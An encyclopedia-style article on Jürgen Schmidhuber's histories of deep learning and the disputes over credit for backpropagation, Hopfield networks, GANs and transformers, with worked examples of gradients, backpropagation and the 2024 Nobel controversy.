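# Jürgen Schmidhuber's histories of AI: the "Miraculous Year 1990-1991", the "Annotated History" and the disputes over credit

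## What the histories say and how they give credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, and at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA. He and his former student Sepp Hochreiter wrote the 1997 paper on LSTM, a neural network with a long memory. In September 2026 he also became Chief Scientific Advisor of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, according to its announcement *The Next Frontier* (2026).

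Since 2013 Schmidhuber has published a series of histories of artificial intelligence. He argues that his group at the Technical University of Munich first published many of the ideas behind today's systems in 1990 and 1991, a period he calls the Miraculous Year. He credits much of the rest to people he says the usual histories leave out, including Alexey Ivakhnenko in Soviet Ukraine, Seppo Linnainmaa in Finland, and Shun-Ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Researchers have argued about these claims for more than ten years, on mailing lists, at conferences and in the press. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a paper on machine learning as a research community, includes the disputes in a list of affairs in which members of that community took sides.

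### Networks, weights and gradients

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. In the simplest case a single output unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by its weight:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the desired targets. Gradient descent does this in small steps. Each step computes the error, for instance E = (y − t)², where y is the output and t is the target, and how E would change if a weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error: new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. For example, with a single weight of 1, an input of 2 and a target of 6, the output is 2, the error is 16, and the slope is 2 · (2 − 6) · 2 = −16. If η is 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8,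 the output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight towards 3, where the error is zero.

Deep networks stack many layers of units, so an early weight affects the error only through all the later layers. Backpropagation efficiently computes how the error changes with each weight, in one backward pass through the layers. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so it can carry information from one step of a sequence to the next. Over a thousand steps, the signal passes through the same weights a thousand times, so for training the network is about as deep as one with a thousand layers. This is why recurrent networks take up so much of Schmidhuber's account of "very deep" learning.

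### The texts and their revisions

The series starts with *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), a timeline in which Schmidhuber set his own early work among the highlights of deep learning since 1962, after three months of inviting corrections from experts online. "As a machine learning researcher I am obsessed with proper credit assignment," he wrote in the opening note. In machine learning, credit assignment means working out which weights caused an error, and he often plays on the double meaning. In 2014 he wrote a blog post on who invented backpropagation, which he updated in 2025.

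Schmidhuber's tone sharpened in June 2015, just after Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three of the best-known researchers in the field, surveyed deep learning in *Nature*. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), whose title uses the trio's own name for themselves, responded with nine numbered points. Nearly all were about ideas whose earlier sources the survey did not cite.

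Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2019), subtitled "Our Miraculous Year 1990-1991", centres on the Munich claim. It appeared in October 2019 and has been on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and he has continued to revise the web version into 2026. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) has the widest scope of the histories, starting with Leibniz and the chain rule of calculus in 1676. He posted two versions in December 2022 and the third, now current, on 29 December 2025. The current version has 97 pages and more than 600 references. arXiv's administrators noted in 2022 that the history shared a good deal of text with the Miraculous Year. He has also written a set of posts titled "Who invented ...?", on convolutional networks, generative adversarial networks, transformers, residual learning, distillation, the computer and the transistor, among others.

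The newest piece, "Munich 1991: the Roots of the Current AI Boom", dates from 18 June 2026. In its preface, David Ha of Sakana AI places "virtually every core building block" of modern systems within a few months in 1991, as akmaier reports in *Five Months in Munich*. Schmidhuber joined Ha's company three months later.

Schmidhuber wrote that many of the ideas from the "Miraculous Year" appeared "within fewer than 12 months", but the chapter headings of the Annotated History date the Munich work from February 1990 to June 1991, which is sixteen months. The period is shorter than a year only if one leaves out the earliest reports or dates the February 1990 report by its revision that November. The difference doesn't affect his priority claims, because the later work he compares with the Munich work came years afterwards.

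### New names for old reports

The February 2026 version of the "Miraculous Year" covers the same old technical reports as the 2021 revision, but Schmidhuber uses different names for them.

In 2021 his eighth chapter was about "Fast Weight Programmers", networks that learn to set the weights of other networks, and its heading included "Like Transformer Variants". In 2026 he says the 1991 report describes an "unnormalized linear Transformer" and refers the reader to "the T in ChatGPT". He calls his 1991 method of first training a stack of recurrent networks to predict their inputs "the P in ChatGPT". (GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer.) In the 2021 text he recalls that he used to call training one network to imitate another "collapsing" or "compressing", and says that people now also call it "distilling". In the 2026 text he calls it "neural network distillation" and mentions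 DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models rely on the technique. For the principle behind LSTM, formerly "constant error flow", he now also uses "deep residual learning", the term that the 2015 network ResNet made popular.

New names can help readers, few of whom would know in 2026 what a fast weight programmer is. But each new name also implies that two methods are the same, which is a large claim because the product in the label has many parts that the old report lacks. Readers who know what "unnormalized" and "linear" mean can tell that the 1991 Munich report did not contain the transformer that OpenAI uses, but others could easily conclude from "the T in ChatGPT" that it did.

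As the names changed, so did Schmidhuber's evidence for the work's importance. In 2021 he pointed to more than three billion devices running networks from his group's line of work. In 2026 he pointed to citations, saying that the two scientific articles with the most Google Scholar citations within three years, excluding manuals, are "directly based" on the 1991 work. Both measure the success of later work, and how much credit the 1991 work deserves for that success is disputed.

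### The rule for credit

The 2015 critique opens with a principle that Schmidhuber has applied ever since: the inventor of an important method should get credit for inventing it. If someone else popularizes it, "the popularizer should get credit for popularizing it (but not for inventing it)". He doesn't fault researchers for reinventing a method, but says they must acknowledge the earlier work from the time they learn of it. He takes this standard from mathematics, where anyone publishing a new theorem is expected to make clear whose proof technique it resembles.

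Most scientists would accept this rule. It is milder than Schmidhuber's reputation suggests, since it allows for honest reinvention and gives real credit for making something work widely. He is less mild when arguing. He told Analytics India Magazine that LeCun had committed plagiarism, "which may be unintentional or not". By using one word for both cases, he erases the distinction he draws in his own rule.

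The rule doesn't specify how alike two methods must be before the later one counts as a reinvention, or how to treat an invention that arrives in stages. Most of the disputes depend on these two questions. LSTM, for example, developed through Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, a 1995 technical report, the 1997 journal paper, and a gate added around 1999 that is part of the version everybody uses.

### Objections and replies

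Some of Schmidhuber's colleagues think he should not be writing this history. He quotes their objection, "you are part of history not a historian", from a 2021 debate on Connectionists, a mailing list for neural network researchers. In a disclaimer near the start of the *Annotated History*, he answers that he knows more about the subject than those who have tried to summarise it before, so he should record and spread what he knows, even if that makes him look partial. He says his own team's work features prominently because the most cited networks build on it, and that future historians can correct any bias.

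His expertise is a good answer to the charge that he might get facts wrong, but it helps less with the bigger risk, which is bias in selection and emphasis. Chapters 11 to 16 of the Annotated History all start from work that his own group did in those sixteen months, while the nine chapters before them cover everything from 1676 to the 1990s. But much of the work he recovers brings him no personal credit. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) singled out four points from the latest version of his critique of the Turing Award, and all four concerned other people's work: Lenz and Ising's recurrent model of the 1920s, Rosenblatt's networks of around 1960, Amari's training method of 1967 and Fukushima's designs of 1969 and 1979. He also gives references that anyone can look up. The *Nature* survey he attacked was also written by three participants, so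 the objection, taken strictly, would disqualify both sides.

Schmidhuber's longest-running institutional complaint is about the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Association for Computing Machinery gave it to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, as *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM put it. Schmidhuber went through the association's justification and the laureates' 2021 lecture point by point, listing what he regards as factual errors. Under his own rule, the "engineering" half of the citation could largely stand, but he has to contest the word "conceptual".

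LeCun objects to Schmidhuber's rule for giving credit, as he understands it. In July 2022 Schmidhuber accused him of presenting old ideas without credit in a paper on autonomous machine intelligence. LeCun replied in an interview with Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber seems to think whoever has "the germ of an idea" should get all the credit for what comes after. LeCun sees a chain of contributions in which somebody has the idea and tries it on toy problems, somebody makes it work at scale on real ones, and somebody puts it into products. In his view, the hard part often starts after the idea. He said he could write f(x) = 0 and every theoretical statement in science would reduce to it, given suitable meanings for f and x.

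In a later article in the same magazine, Schmidhuber responded that priority in science depends on facts such as the time stamps of publications and patents, not on a vote. "Einstein did not build the GPS," he added, meaning that the person who supplied the theory keeps the credit for it even if someone else builds the device.

LeCun misdescribes the written rule, which does give the populariser a share. The f(x) = 0 remark is the better argument. Any two methods look the same if described generally enough, so a time stamp can't establish priority until both sides agree on what the method was. The Einstein comparison does not help Schmidhuber as much as he seems to think. Physicists credit Einstein with relativity, which satellite navigation has to take into account, but not with inventing satellite navigation in 1915. By the same standard, a 1991 Munich report would earn credit for fast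 weight programmers and the mathematics they share with some transformers, but not for "the T in ChatGPT". akmaier, in an article written with some help from AI, reaches a similar position, arguing that researchers should cite earlier work honestly and treat scaling and stabilising as contributions in their own right.

### Date, sameness and influence

A claim that somebody "did it first" contains three questions, and a yes to one of them is no evidence for the others.

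The question of date is whether the earlier work was published when Schmidhuber says it was. He dates ideas by publication, including other people's. Alan Turing wrote down ideas about learning recurrent networks in 1948, but his report was published only decades later, so the *Annotated History* credits the first published learning network of that kind to work from around 1972, chiefly Amari's. The dates given for the Munich work are usually those of technical reports, which the university issued itself without peer review. Reviewed versions mostly followed soon after. One idea can therefore have several dates, and it matters which of the documents already contains the part that later became famous.

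Two methods may have identical equations, one may be a special case of the other, or they may share only a principle. Schmidhuber's boldest claim based on identical equations is that Adrien-Marie Legendre published the first neural network in 1805. Legendre's method of least squares fits a weighted sum to data by minimising squared errors, which is exactly what the one-unit network described above does. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but whether it makes Legendre a founder of neural networks depends on whether the term refers to an equation or to a programme of building learning machines out of many such units. Historical records cannot settle that question of definition.

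An earlier work influenced a later one if the later authors knew it and built on it. The best evidence is citations and acknowledgements, followed by people involved in both works. One of Schmidhuber's stronger examples concerns networks that learn where to look in an image. In 2010 Hugo Larochelle and Hinton described theirs as, to their knowledge, "the first implemented system for combining glimpses" that trains recognition and gaze together. Schmidhuber had summarised a similar system in a 1990 paper. He says that Hinton reviewed it, and his reference lists Hinton among the volume's four editors. Hinton therefore very probably saw the paper, but he may not have remembered it twenty years later, and "to our knowledge" may have been sincere. Under Schmidhuber's rule, he and Larochelle need only correct the record once somebody reminds them. If no link is found, the earlier author still has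 priority, but the method spread through the reinvention.

### The Omega timeline

The last chapter of the *Annotated History* moves from neural networks to the history of the universe. Schmidhuber says that in 2014 he found "a beautiful pattern of exponential acceleration" in this history. He repeatedly divides the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang by four and counts each result back from a point near the year 2040, which he calls Omega, after the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin. He says each resulting date matches what he considers one of the most important events ever, with errors "mostly below 10 percent". Fifteen divisions reduce the interval to just under 13 years.

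| Divisions by 4 | Years before Omega | Event he matches to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 billion | Life on Earth |
| 2 | 863 million | Animal-like, mobile life |
| 3 | 216 million | Mammals |
| 4 | 54 million | First primates |
| 5 | 13.5 million | First hominids |
| 6 | 3.4 million | First stone tools |
| 7 | 842,000 | Controlled fire |
| 8 | 211,000 | Anatomically modern humans |
| 9 | 52,600 | Behaviourally modern humans |
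| 10 | 13,200 | Farming and settlements |
| 11 | 3,290 | Iron Age population growth |
| 12 | 823 | Guns and rockets in China |
| 13 | 206 | Industrial revolution |
| 14 | 51 | End of the Cold War, the Web, modern AI |
| 15 | 13 | Cheap AI with human brain power |

The fourteenth step falls in 1989. Schmidhuber's list of its events includes the Web, the first self-driving cars in traffic, his own 1987 diploma thesis and then the Miraculous Year, with eight numbered achievements. The fifteenth step falls in 2027, though he writes 2029. After Omega, he expects self-replicating robot factories to take Mercury apart for materials and AIs to fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He thinks the AIs will mostly be interested in one another, just as humans are more interested in other humans than in ants.

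Some of the matches are good. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, and the earliest mammals or their nearest relatives lived somewhat over 200 million years ago. Other matches are poor. The oldest widely accepted animal fossils date from about 575 million years ago, so the second step misses by nearly 300 million years, unless "animal-like" includes creatures that left no generally accepted trace. The eighth step fitted anatomically modern humans well in 2014, when the usual figure for their age was 200,000 years, but in 2017 researchers dated the early *Homo sapiens* fossils of Jebel Irhoud in Morocco to about 300,000 years ago.

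Even perfect matches would prove little, because he chose the events. On a logarithmic scale, a margin of 10 percent either side of each target covers about a seventh of the distance between one target and the next. With seven candidate milestones in each gap, one should hit by luck, and seven are easy to find. Complex cells and the rise of oxygen in the air fall between his first two steps and go unmentioned. Writing, at a little over 5,000 years, falls between farming and the Iron Age, and Gutenberg's press falls between Chinese guns and the steam engine. He lists population growth in the Iron Age but leaves out writing, which is hard to explain except by the dates. He also reports having tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, and that "only quarters seem to work". Trying several ratios and keeping the one that fits is another way to produce a pattern by chance, though he meant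 it to make the pattern more striking.

Schmidhuber does tell readers to take all of this "with a grain of salt", in brackets at the fifteenth step, just before the passage on robot factories.

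## Before 1990: backpropagation and the first deep networks

Engineers use backpropagation to train nearly all of today's neural networks, so whoever invented it has a claim to credit across the whole field. Most researchers in the 1980s learned the method from a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Schmidhuber says Seppo Linnainmaa published it in 1970, in a master's thesis about rounding errors.

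### One backward pass

Take a network with just two weights in a row. The first unit multiplies the input x = 1 by w₁ = 2 and passes on h = 2. The second multiplies h by w₂ = 3, so the output is y = 6. The target is 5, and the error is E = ½(y − 5)² = 0.5. Backpropagation starts from the error and works towards the input:

- ∂E/∂y = y − 5 = 1
- ∂E/∂w₂ = ∂E/∂y · h = 1 · 2 = 2
- ∂E/∂h = ∂E/∂y · w₂ = 1 · 3 = 3
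- ∂E/∂w₁ = ∂E/∂h · x = 3 · 1 = 3

A small increase in w₁ therefore raises the error by about three times that increase. Trial and error gives the same answer. With w₁ = 2.01, the output is 6.03 and the error is 0.53045, a rise of about 0.03. But this method needs one run of the network for the starting error and another for each weight, so a network with a million weights needs a million and one runs. The backward pass finds all the slopes together because it computes ∂E/∂y once and reuses it for everything before the output.

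In 1982 the mathematician Philip Wolfe pointed out that computing a function together with all its slopes usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone, not n + 1 times, as Griewank recounts in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012). The method needs more memory, because the computer must keep intermediate values such as h until the backward pass reaches them. The saving also depends on having a single output, the error. With m outputs, the amount of computation grows roughly m-fold.

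Schmidhuber rejects the claim, made by some researchers, that backpropagation is just Leibniz's chain rule. He replies that it is an efficient way of applying the chain rule to big networks, and that there are many inefficient ways. He is right about this. A network with one input, ten layers of ten units and one output has ten billion routes from input to output. Multiplying the slopes along every route and adding up the products is a correct use of Leibniz's rule, but impractical. The backward pass gets the same result by going through each of the 920 connections once.

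### From flight paths to neural networks

Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, set out a sequence that he has kept to, with small changes, ever since.

| Year | Who | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Henry Kelley | Passes derivatives back stage by stage to find the best flight path |
| 1962 | Stuart Dreyfus | Derives the control theorists' method from the chain rule alone |
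| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Gives the general method for any network of operations, with FORTRAN code |
| 1973 | Stuart Dreyfus | Uses it to adjust the parameters of a controller |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Discusses neural networks briefly in his Harvard thesis |
| 1980 | Bert Speelpenning | Writes a program that derives the backward pass automatically |
| 1981–82 | Paul Werbos | Applies the efficient method to neural networks |
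| 1985 | David Parker; Yann LeCun | Publish related methods for neural networks |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Show useful internal representations and make the method popular |

Schmidhuber treats Kelley as a precursor because the control theorists of the 1960s passed derivatives only from one stage to the stage just before it. Their methods did not handle connections that skip stages, or save work where most connections are missing. The gap between Kelley and Linnainmaa is fairly narrow, and Schmidhuber allowed in 2014 that "perhaps such enhancements seemed obvious to the authors". Someone who thinks they were obvious will date the invention to 1960. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the technique, similarly traces the essence of the method, in continuous time, to the control theory of Lev Pontryagin's school in Moscow.

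Linnainmaa wanted to know how far small rounding errors in a long calculation would throw off the result, and was not interested in training anything. An error of δ at some step shifts the result by about δ times the slope of the result with respect to that step, so he needed the slope for every step, which a backward pass computes. He told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. The mathematics is the same as in the two-weight example and covers networks of any shape, so there is a very strong case that his method is the same as backpropagation.

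The date is a little less certain. Griewank, a mathematician who worked on these methods for decades and rediscovered the idea himself in 1987, reports that a chemical engineer he calls Ostrowski "discovered and used it some five years earlier". But Ostrowski and his colleagues didn't publish until 1971, and Schmidhuber dates by publication, so Linnainmaa is still first by a year. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) also gives 1970 as the most likely date, and calls automatic differentiation "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

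There is very little sign that Linnainmaa's thesis influenced later work. He wrote it in Finnish, published some of its results in English only in 1976, and did not present them as an efficient way to compute gradients. Griewank says there was "little resonance" until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Schmidhuber points out that the software packages PyTorch and TensorFlow now use Linnainmaa's general method. But Speelpenning, who first automated the method, arrived at it through compiler design, after his supervisor asked him for a program that would generate derivative code.

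### Werbos and Rumelhart

Werbos's claim is different because he wanted to train networks from the start. He said in a 1993 interview that he had the method by about 1971 and got it from Freud. Freud had described emotional charge flowing backwards along an association, from an effect to its cause, and Werbos turned that into derivatives. His committee at Harvard told him to find a patron. He tried Marvin Minsky, the leading AI researcher at MIT, and explained that the method worked if smooth neurons replaced all-or-nothing ones. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so there is no useful derivative to pass back. Minsky answered that everybody knew neurons sent ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos simplified the idea until the committee found it too trivial for a doctorate. He graduated in 1974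 with a thesis on forecasting nationalism, which used backpropagation to fit the model to the data.

Linnainmaa and Werbos both have a claim to priority, but Werbos's influence is hard to establish, even though he worked independently, had neural networks in mind and eventually published the method. Rumelhart, who rediscovered it in 1982, said in a 1995 interview that he hadn't known of Werbos's work. He had started from a training rule for a single layer, by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, and asked how to extend it to several. He did know of an earlier attempt by Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, who wrote about "back-propagating errors" in 1962 but had only makeshift rules for doing it. If anyone's influence on the 1986 paper is on record, it is that of Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff, though none of them had the algorithm.

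Hinton was slow to see the value of backpropagation. When Rumelhart described it to him in 1982, he objected that it would get stuck in poor solutions, and worked instead on a method of his own, the Boltzmann machine. He came back to backpropagation after more than a year because Boltzmann machines were very slow. None of his students would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend. His first test network had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and had to reproduce at the output whichever input was on. Three hidden units are too few to give each input its own unit, so the network had to learn a code. Hinton looked at the weights, did not see the binary code he expected, and decided that the method had failed. Then he saw that the error was zero, because the network had learned a different code that used values between 0 and 1.

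### The Honda Prize exchange

That experiment is a small example of what Hinton says he contributed. In April 2020 Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique of the 2019 Honda Prize, which a Japanese foundation had awarded to Hinton. He listed six attributions in its press release that he called false or misleading, including that Hinton had invented backpropagation. Hinton answered on Reddit, as reported in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three of them had failed to cite those people because they did not know the history. Hinton claimed only to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this had made it popular.

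Schmidhuber had already said nearly the same thing in his 2014 survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, which credits the 1986 paper with helping to popularise backpropagation by "experimentally demonstrating the emergence of useful internal representations in hidden layers". So he and Hinton hardly disagree about who did what. The false statement came from Honda, and Hinton called such statements in the press "completely wrong".

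The rest of the complaint concerns the years in between. Under Schmidhuber's rule, a reinventor must credit the earlier work after learning of it, and some of that work was known early. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* notes that in 1989 Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural network researcher, named Bryson and Ho's 1969 book and Werbos's 1974 thesis as the first known instances of backpropagation. Yet Schmidhuber found that in their 2015 *Nature* survey, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio cited their own papers on backpropagation "plus a few others", which included Werbos but not Linnainmaa or the control theorists. That omission is much harder to excuse than the one in 1986, when Rumelhart and his colleagues had never heard of any of these earlier researchers.

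### Growing layers in Ukraine, gradient descent in Japan

Schmidhuber's wider claim is that deep learning was "alive and kicking" in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly outside the English-speaking world. His first witness is the method that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. In its best-known form, each unit takes two inputs, u and v, and computes

z = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃u² + a₄v² + a₅uv

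Ordinary regression chooses the six coefficients that bring z closest to the target. Each pair of inputs gives one candidate unit, so ten inputs give 45. The method then tests the candidates on data not used in the regression, keeps the best and discards the rest. The outputs of the remaining units become inputs to the next layer, and the method adds layers until another no longer helps. A 1971 paper described a network with eight layers. Since each layer can double the degree of the polynomial, such a network can represent polynomials of degree 256.

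I would be perverse to deny that this is deep learning.

The network has many layers, and each learns by building on the features from the layer before it. But the method has no backward pass. It fits every unit directly to the final target, and once it has fixed a layer, errors in later layers can't change it. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, and he notes that Ivakhnenko never used the term "deep learning", which Rina Dechter introduced to machine learning in 1986.

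Shun-Ichi Amari's 1967 proposal is closer to present practice. He suggested training all the layers of a network together by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch instead of waiting for the whole data set. He and his student Saito tried it on a five-layer network to separate classes that no straight line could divide, but only two of the layers could learn. Stochastic gradient descent also does not specify how to compute the gradients, and Schmidhuber accepts that backpropagation is generally more efficient than Amari's method. Rumelhart readily believed that Amari had made the discovery independently, but added that "he didn't do anything with it", which overlooks Saito's experiment.

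*Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter of a Polish university course, attributes the neglect of this work to Amari's publishing in Japanese, but that is true only of the experiment. The theory appeared in English, in an American engineering journal.

In 1969 Kunihiko Fukushima, also in Japan, introduced rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In 1979 he built the Neocognitron, which alternates layers that detect local patterns with layers that reduce the resolution. Today's image networks have the same basic layout, though Alex Waibel was the one who combined convolutions with backpropagation, in 1987, for speech recognition.

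### What Minsky and Papert stopped

Textbooks often say instead that Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that neural networks were too limited, and that researchers dropped them until the 1980s. *History of Neural Networks Research*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, goes from *Perceptrons* to Werbos, Parker and Rumelhart and mentions nobody from Ukraine, Finland or Japan in between.

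The simplest limit concerns "exclusive or", where a unit should switch on if exactly one of two inputs, u and v, is on. A single threshold unit switches on when w₁u + w₂v exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then their sum also exceeds θ, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert also proved harder results, for instance that single-layer perceptrons can't tell whether a figure is connected.

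Schmidhuber objects that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had solved the problem four years before *Perceptrons* came out. This is easy to check for "exclusive or", which a single one of their units can compute as z = u + v − 2uv. Because the unit multiplies its inputs, it doesn't need a second layer. This doesn't show that their method could handle connectedness, or that *Perceptrons* was wrong about the machines it discussed.

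Work in the United States did falter, but partly for reasons unrelated to the book. Widrow and Hoff tried for years in the early 1960s to train two layers at once, and failed because their units used hard step functions. Hoff left for Intel, where he helped to invent the microprocessor, and Widrow turned to adaptive filters and antennas. Widrow later said that they "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Minsky, who was not a neutral witness, told the sociologist Mikel Olazaran that the field had lacked good ideas, not money. But Werbos had a good idea and still spent years looking for a patron, which suggests that a good idea wasn't enough. The usual story describes the mood at a few American universities fairly well, but not what people were doing in Kyiv or Japan.

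### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

The dispute came back in October 2024, when John Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Hopfield with an associative memory that can store and reconstruct patterns, and Hinton with a method that finds properties in data by itself.

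Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in *IAIFI Research Panel*, a mailing list post under the name Juergen (2025). He said the two had republished methods that Ivakhnenko and Amari developed in the 1960s and 1970s, and had failed to credit either researcher even in later surveys.

The case about Hopfield is the stronger half. Schmidhuber says that Amari's learning version of the Lenz-Ising model was already a Hopfield network in 1972, and that Hopfield republished it ten years later with an analysis of how much it can store. Such a network stores a pattern of +1s and −1s by giving each pair of units a weight equal to the product of their two values. For the pattern (1, −1, 1), the weights are w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = 1 and w₂₃ = −1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (1, 1, 1), the second unit's weighted inputs add up to −1 − 1 = −2. Because the sum is negative, the unit flips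 to −1, which restores the pattern.

Hopfield also defined an energy for the network, E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is the value of unit i. Each update of a single unit lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged; in the example it falls from 1 to −3. This let physicists study memory with the tools they used for magnets. Amari published the learning network first and ought to have been cited, but a prize in physics could reasonably reward what Hopfield did with it.

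Another candidate besides Amari is Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of brain modelling, who claimed the network for himself. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he pointed to his papers of 1967 to 1972 and to a 1983 paper with Michael Cohen. The physicist Sara Solla replied that the journal had received the 1983 paper in August 1982, four months after Hopfield's came out. Grossberg said he and Cohen had first submitted it in 1980, to a journal that then folded. He also said he "was told" that Hopfield had known his work, and Solla answered that nobody could verify that. She compared the 27,946 citations of Hopfield's 1982 paper with the 118 of one of Grossberg's from 1971, which is evidence of influence but doesn't help establish who came first.

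Solla also pointed out that the academy honoured Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, not for backpropagation. She was not answering Schmidhuber, but her point is relevant to his argument too. The Boltzmann machine adds chance and hidden units to Hopfield's network. It learns by comparing how often two units are on together when the network is given data and when it runs freely, and it changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference. In the *Annotated History*, Schmidhuber complains that later accounts do not relate the Boltzmann machine to older work, and he cites a 1963 paper by Roy Glauber and a 1975 paper by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick. Both papers are about the physics of magnets, and neither has a learning rule. Ivakhnenko has priority for training deep networks, but his method of fitting polynomials does not resemble either of the models in the academy's announcement.

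The entrepreneur and academic Vivek Wadhwa took a milder view than Schmidhuber. In *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point* (2024), he wrote that Hinton deserved his recognition but that Werbos and Amari should get more. Hinton said that Terrence Sejnowski, with whom he had developed the Boltzmann machine, "could easily have been the third person named". In the 1980s the two had agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for the machine. Hinton recalled in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that Sejnowski refused his half because he thought the prize was also for later work in which he had been less involved. They used the money to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with unorthodox theories of the brain.

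## Two claims from 1990-1991: adversarial networks and transformers

In the disputes over generative adversarial networks and transformers, unlike the one over backpropagation, Schmidhuber is seeking credit for his own reports. Adversarial networks were for several years the leading way to make realistic artificial images, and the transformer underlies ChatGPT and most other large language models. In the 2026 abstract of the "Miraculous Year", Schmidhuber claims to have published the "principles" of both, a more careful word than those in some of his chapter headings.

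### The curious controller

In 1990 Schmidhuber described a learning system with two parts. A controller chooses actions, and a world model predicts what the controller will observe next. The model learns to reduce its prediction error. The controller earns a reward when that error is large, so it learns to seek situations that the model still predicts poorly. He called this artificial curiosity.

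Suppose one switch turns on a lamp and another sets off a coin toss. After a few trials the model predicts the lamp correctly, so the reward disappears and the controller gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and moves on. But the best possible prediction for the coin is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so the controller can collect reward from the coin forever while the model learns nothing.

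In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out this weakness himself and changed the reward. The new system rewarded the controller when the model's predictions became more reliable, which never happens with a coin. He reported an experiment in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. With the improved system, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber (2010) also lists the 1990 version among the systems he had implemented.

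The first report certainly dates from February 1990 and the first peer-reviewed paper from August 1991, both more than twenty years before the work Schmidhuber compares them with.

### The game of 2014

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce new examples that resemble a given collection, such as photographs of faces. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers z into a pattern G(z). The discriminator receives a pattern and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pattern came from the real data. Both networks work on the same quantity:

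min over G, max over D: V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Each E is an average, the first over real patterns x and the second over generated ones. The discriminator changes its weights to raise V, and the generator changes its weights to lower V. If D is 0.9 for a real image and 0.2 for a generated one, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, V falls to about −1.02.

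For any fixed generator, the best discriminator compares how common a pattern is in the two sources. If a pattern is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data, the discriminator outputs 3/4. Goodfellow and his colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum when the generator matches the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. They tested the method on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. By a rough estimate of likelihood, their network beat three older methods on the digits and came second on the faces.

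### Is a GAN a kind of curiosity?

Schmidhuber (2019) argued that generative adversarial networks are a special case of his 1990 work on artificial curiosity. In his mapping, the generator is the controller and the discriminator is the world model. The environment only returns 1 if an output belongs to a given set and 0 if it doesn't.

The algebra is correct. When the target output for a generated pattern is 0, the discriminator's usual logarithmic error is −log(1 − D(G(z))). A controller that maximises this error minimises the second term of V, as a GAN's generator does.

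The real data are harder to fit in. An image generator will almost never reproduce a training image exactly, so such an environment would return 0 every time. The world model could then reduce its error to zero by always predicting 0, and the generator would learn nothing about faces. A GAN avoids this because half of the patterns in each training step come from the data set. Schmidhuber gets the same effect by replacing the controller's output with real patterns in a pre-wired share of the trials. His general framework allows this step, but his 1991 description of the curious controller doesn't mention it.

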